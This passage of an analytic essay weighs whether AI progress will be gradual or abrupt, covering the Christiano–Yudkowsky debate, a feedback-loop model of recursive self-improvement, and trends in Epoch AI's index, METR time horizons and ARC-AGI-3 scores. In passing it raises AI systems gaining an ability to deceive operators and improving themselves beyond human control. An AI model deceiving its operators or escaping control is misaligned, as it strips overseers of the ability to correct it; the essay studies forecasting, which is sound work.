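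In reply, Christiano proposes measuring usefulness itself. He agrees that neglected properties of a technology can change suddenly, and he explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans this way. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, not for their ability to build spaceships, so that ability could appear quickly. AI developers, however, select for usefulness directly, so if a general ability makes systems more useful, they will build a crude version as soon as they can and improve it from there.

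AI Impacts' data support the distinction, since features of a product jumped much more often than its overall performance. Customers pay for programs that write code or answer questions, so those abilities should improve steadily, but nobody sells the ability to deceive an operator. If that ability comes as a side effect of others, it is more like the altitude of the Paris Gun's shells than the price of a transistor, and Christiano's argument gives less reason to expect it to improve gradually.

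Christiano also expects dangerous systems to have predecessors that can do practically the same thing more slowly. If one system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have done it first. Yudkowsky thinks that the predecessor may have existed for only weeks or hours, or that nobody used it for anything important.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet. Christiano argued that if a world-changing system could come from nowhere, then products worth $100 billion a year should come from nowhere too. Yudkowsky blamed regulation for the absence of such products. He thought most industries leave so little room for clever improvements that only something like Bitcoin, which regulators could not easily stop, can make a fortune suddenly. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted very little in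 advance, so Yudkowsky could not claim credit when events turned out to be abrupt. That is a fair criticism of the forecasting record, but a view that makes few early predictions can still be correct.

Economic output is weak evidence for deciding whether AI progress will be smooth or discontinuous. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* cites Britain's output, which follows a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution, as an example of how gradual great changes are. But the Industrial Revolution is barely visible on that curve, which can also support Yudkowsky's view. He expects output to stay on trend until the end because many things other than technology keep it there.

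The two also disagreed about what to plot for AI. When Christiano proposed measuring how fast AI researchers make progress, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested the amount of computing needed to do a fixed task, which falls as methods improve, or the quality of results achievable on a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought such figures would be interesting but saw no clear connection to anything important. Christiano conceded that it might be hard to combine many tasks into one measure that people care about. Hardware engineers did not have this problem with data storage, because they could measure every disk's capacity in bits.

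### When computers do the research

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) argues that Moore's law may not continue at its old rate once AI systems design the chips, because it describes what human engineers achieved, and their brains did not get faster as the chips did. Suppose people double the speed of chips every two years, and programs that think at human speed then take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in all. Physical limits would intervene long before that, but a forecast that assumed a constant two-year doubling time would still be badly wrong.

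This version leaves out the rising difficulty of research. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that research effort had to rise by about 14% for every doubling of the transistor count just to keep growth steady. To include this, write the growth rate of computing power *C* as

growth rate = *k* × *C*^(*φ* − *β*),

where *k* is a constant, *β* measures how quickly research gets harder, and *φ* how strongly better computers increase research effort. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate, *β* is about 0.19. What happens next depends on whether *φ* is larger or smaller than that.

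| Effect of doubling computing power on research effort | *φ* | Each doubling time compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14% longer |
| 14% more effort | 0.19 | The same |
| 41% more effort | 0.5 | 19% shorter |
| Twice the effort | 1 | 43% shorter |

In the last row, if the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings still take less than five years in total. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument. But that row assumes research consists only of thinking. Chip makers also have to build factories and run experiments, and faster thinking speeds these up much less. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, research can never become more than ten times as fast. The same limit applies to a program on a processor with many cores if a tenth of its work can't be run in parallel.

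Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on this, asking whether a slow journal editor would be enough to prevent an acceleration. Christiano answered that he meant the speed of the whole field, including any practical delays. He accepts that AI will eventually speed up its own development enormously, but expects the effect to build up gradually. The pace of research can be modelled as the sum of a human contribution and a faster-growing AI contribution. If the human contribution stays at 1 while the AI contribution starts at one sixteenth and doubles every year, the total goes from 1.06 to 1.13, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. The AI contribution is hardly noticeable at first, matches the human one after four years and dominates soon afterwards, so progress accelerates throughout without a jump.

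Christiano sees no sharp line between systems that can improve themselves and those that cannot. He suggested that even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could have improved itself given a few years of engineering and hardware that never failed, though it might have taken a billion copies billions of years to get started. In his view, the important question is when a system improves itself faster than people can improve it. Ngo doubted the example, because a program that occasionally produces a new idea may still be far from a process in which each improvement leads to more.

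Yudkowsky answers by analogy with nuclear reactors, which can be almost identical yet behave completely differently. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing until something stops it.

His example works for AI if each improvement leads to further improvements. Let *r* be the average number of equally large improvements that follow directly from each one. As long as *r* is below 1, a single improvement by human researchers eventually produces a total of

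1 / (1 − *r*)

improvements, including itself. That is 2 if *r* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. At 1 or above, the total has no limit.

The formula partly supports both sides. It has a real threshold at *r* = 1, as Yudkowsky says, but a loop that approaches the threshold slowly produces clear signs beforehand. If *r* rose by 0.1 a year, the effect of each human improvement would already be multiplied tenfold a year before the threshold. If a new generation of AI raised *r* from 0.5 to 1.1 in one step, there would be hardly any warning.

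The time between improvements also matters. At an *r* of 1.001, output per round takes 693 rounds to double, which is just over a minute if a round takes a tenth of a second and 58 years if it takes a month. A loop that requires a new chip factory every round could therefore cross the threshold without anybody noticing for years, and hardware curves are evidence about this slow kind of loop. A loop that requires only software changes could accelerate rapidly much sooner.

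*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., September 2026) finds that current feedback loops are not strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which means that *r* in the formula is still below 1. Both Yudkowsky and Christiano could accept that result, since neither claims that AI has already crossed the threshold. Telling their views apart would require measuring the strength of the loop repeatedly to see whether it grows in small steps.

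Christiano allows for one kind of sudden takeoff. If people had capable AI systems but refused to use them for AI research, and then changed their minds, years of accumulated ability would affect the pace of research all at once. He also said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from $100 billion in total to a trillion dollars in a single year.

### Epoch's index: faster progress without a jump

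Since the debate of 2021, researchers have developed broader measures of AI progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that a system's score on a test follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the system's capability, *D* the test's difficulty and *a* how steeply the score rises. The researchers estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, so that they fit the known scores as closely as possible. The scale has no natural zero or unit, and only differences between values have a meaning.

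On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, its o1 model 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

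This is a change in rate. Each year at the faster rate puts the index about 0.9 years further ahead of the old trend, so by September 2026 it was about two years ahead. A bend in the line would be weak evidence of acceleration on its own, because the Rosetta Stone method often found accelerations in artificial data that had none. But the faster rate has roughly held. In a later analysis with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

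OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 392 days after GPT-5. At the trend rate of 15 points a year, a 17-point gain should have taken 414 days, so the model arrived about 22 days early. The 22-day estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data, and Epoch AI re-estimates old scores whenever it adds new results. For example, a later table gives o1 a score of 142.7 instead of 142.3.

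| Starting point | Trend of 15 points a year | Trend of 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, at 150 | 22 days ahead | 52 days ahead |
| o1, at 142.3 | 36 days behind | 7 days ahead |
| o1, at 142.7 | 45 days behind | 3 days behind |

GPT-6 Astra was within two months of the trend either way. Rounding alone could explain much of the difference, because half a point corresponds to 12 days.

AI Impacts' usual threshold, a ten-year discontinuity, is too large to be useful here. It would require a system 150 points above the trend, and the entire rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was 41 points. Even a one-year jump of 15 points would be striking, and these figures show no sign of one.

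### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the estimated time skilled people need. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

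These figures also show the horizon doubling faster, every 89 days since 2024 compared with every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the recent doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, at which systems succeed 80% of the time. The size of the acceleration is therefore less certain than its direction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) also lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at the faster rate.

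The choice of baseline matters here too. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, roughly ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5. That put it about a month ahead of an exponential with an 89-day doubling time, but more than three years ahead of a straight line from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, which rises by about two hours a year.

The post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* uses the same pair of systems to question the scale. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it. Epoch AI's index rises in a shallow straight line over the same period. The two measures are easy to reconcile if capability grows with the logarithm of the horizon, because a horizon that doubles regularly also forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But neither measure shows which scale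 is right.

Measuring progress in years ahead of trend partly avoids this problem. A system that reaches some level two months before the trend is two months early on any scale, provided one rescales the trend too. Because whether capability has "doubled" does depend on the scale, time ahead of trend is a safer measure than multiples for AI, although multiples were often more informative for hardware.

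METR's series has since reached the limit of what its tests can measure reliably. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and states that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. According to the post on scales, the horizon grows roughly exponentially with a system's total score on those tasks, so near the top of the range, success on a few more or fewer tasks can change the estimate by many hours. A sudden rise beyond 16 hours might be real or come from a handful of tasks, and a real jump could go unnoticed.

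### Why ARC-AGI-3 scores leapt

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a 125-fold increase in less than six months, while Epoch AI's index stayed close to its trend.

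A discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense can't be calculated here, because the test is new and had no earlier trend. However, the formula behind Epoch AI's index suggests that a steady rise in capability could have produced the leap. Under this formula, scores stay between 0 and 100%, rising slowly near both ends and quickly in the middle. If capability rises by the same amount every month, the score might go from 0.7% to 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. It gains about one percentage point between the first month and the second, but 23 points between the fifth and the sixth.

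To undo the bending, one can convert the score *s* to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which rise in a straight line when capability does.

| Date, 2026 | System | Score | Log-odds | Rise per month since the previous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

On this scale, progress was fast but almost constant. Three results from two companies can't establish a trend, and dating Claude Opus 4.6 from its February release lowers the first rate to about 0.8. But apart from the speed, nothing in the scores suggests that anything abrupt happened between March and September.

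The speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3 still needs an explanation. Epoch AI's index would normally gain about 7 points between March and September, so each point would have had to multiply the odds of success on the test by about 2.4. Either the test separates weaker and stronger systems unusually sharply, or developers improved their systems faster at this kind of task than at others after the test drew attention to it. Bitcoin miners made similarly rapid progress on a calculation after it suddenly became worth money.

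A broad index doesn't leap in this way because it contains tests of many difficulties. At any time, most systems fail nearly all of the hardest tests and pass nearly all of the easiest, so those results are little help in measuring how far apart the systems are. The index depends mainly on tests where scores are in the middle of the range. As scores on one test approach 100%, another test takes its place, and the index keeps rising at about the same rate.

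This makes an index better for tracking overall AI progress, but a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear. Someone who knew in March that the index was rising by 15 points a year could not have predicted GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without also knowing the test's difficulty and steepness. Those are hard to estimate while every system scores close to zero, because the difference between 0.1% and 0.5% may be only a few lucky successes.

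The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects an AI system to the test. The score of 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all companies' systems alike. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the system keeps in view as it works. In log-odds, the difference between the two harnesses is slightly larger than all the progress on the Standard harness since March, although near 100% a single failure can change the log-odds greatly. An AI system's abilities can change this much without new hardware or training, whereas rewriting the software around a disk cannot make it store 300 times as much.
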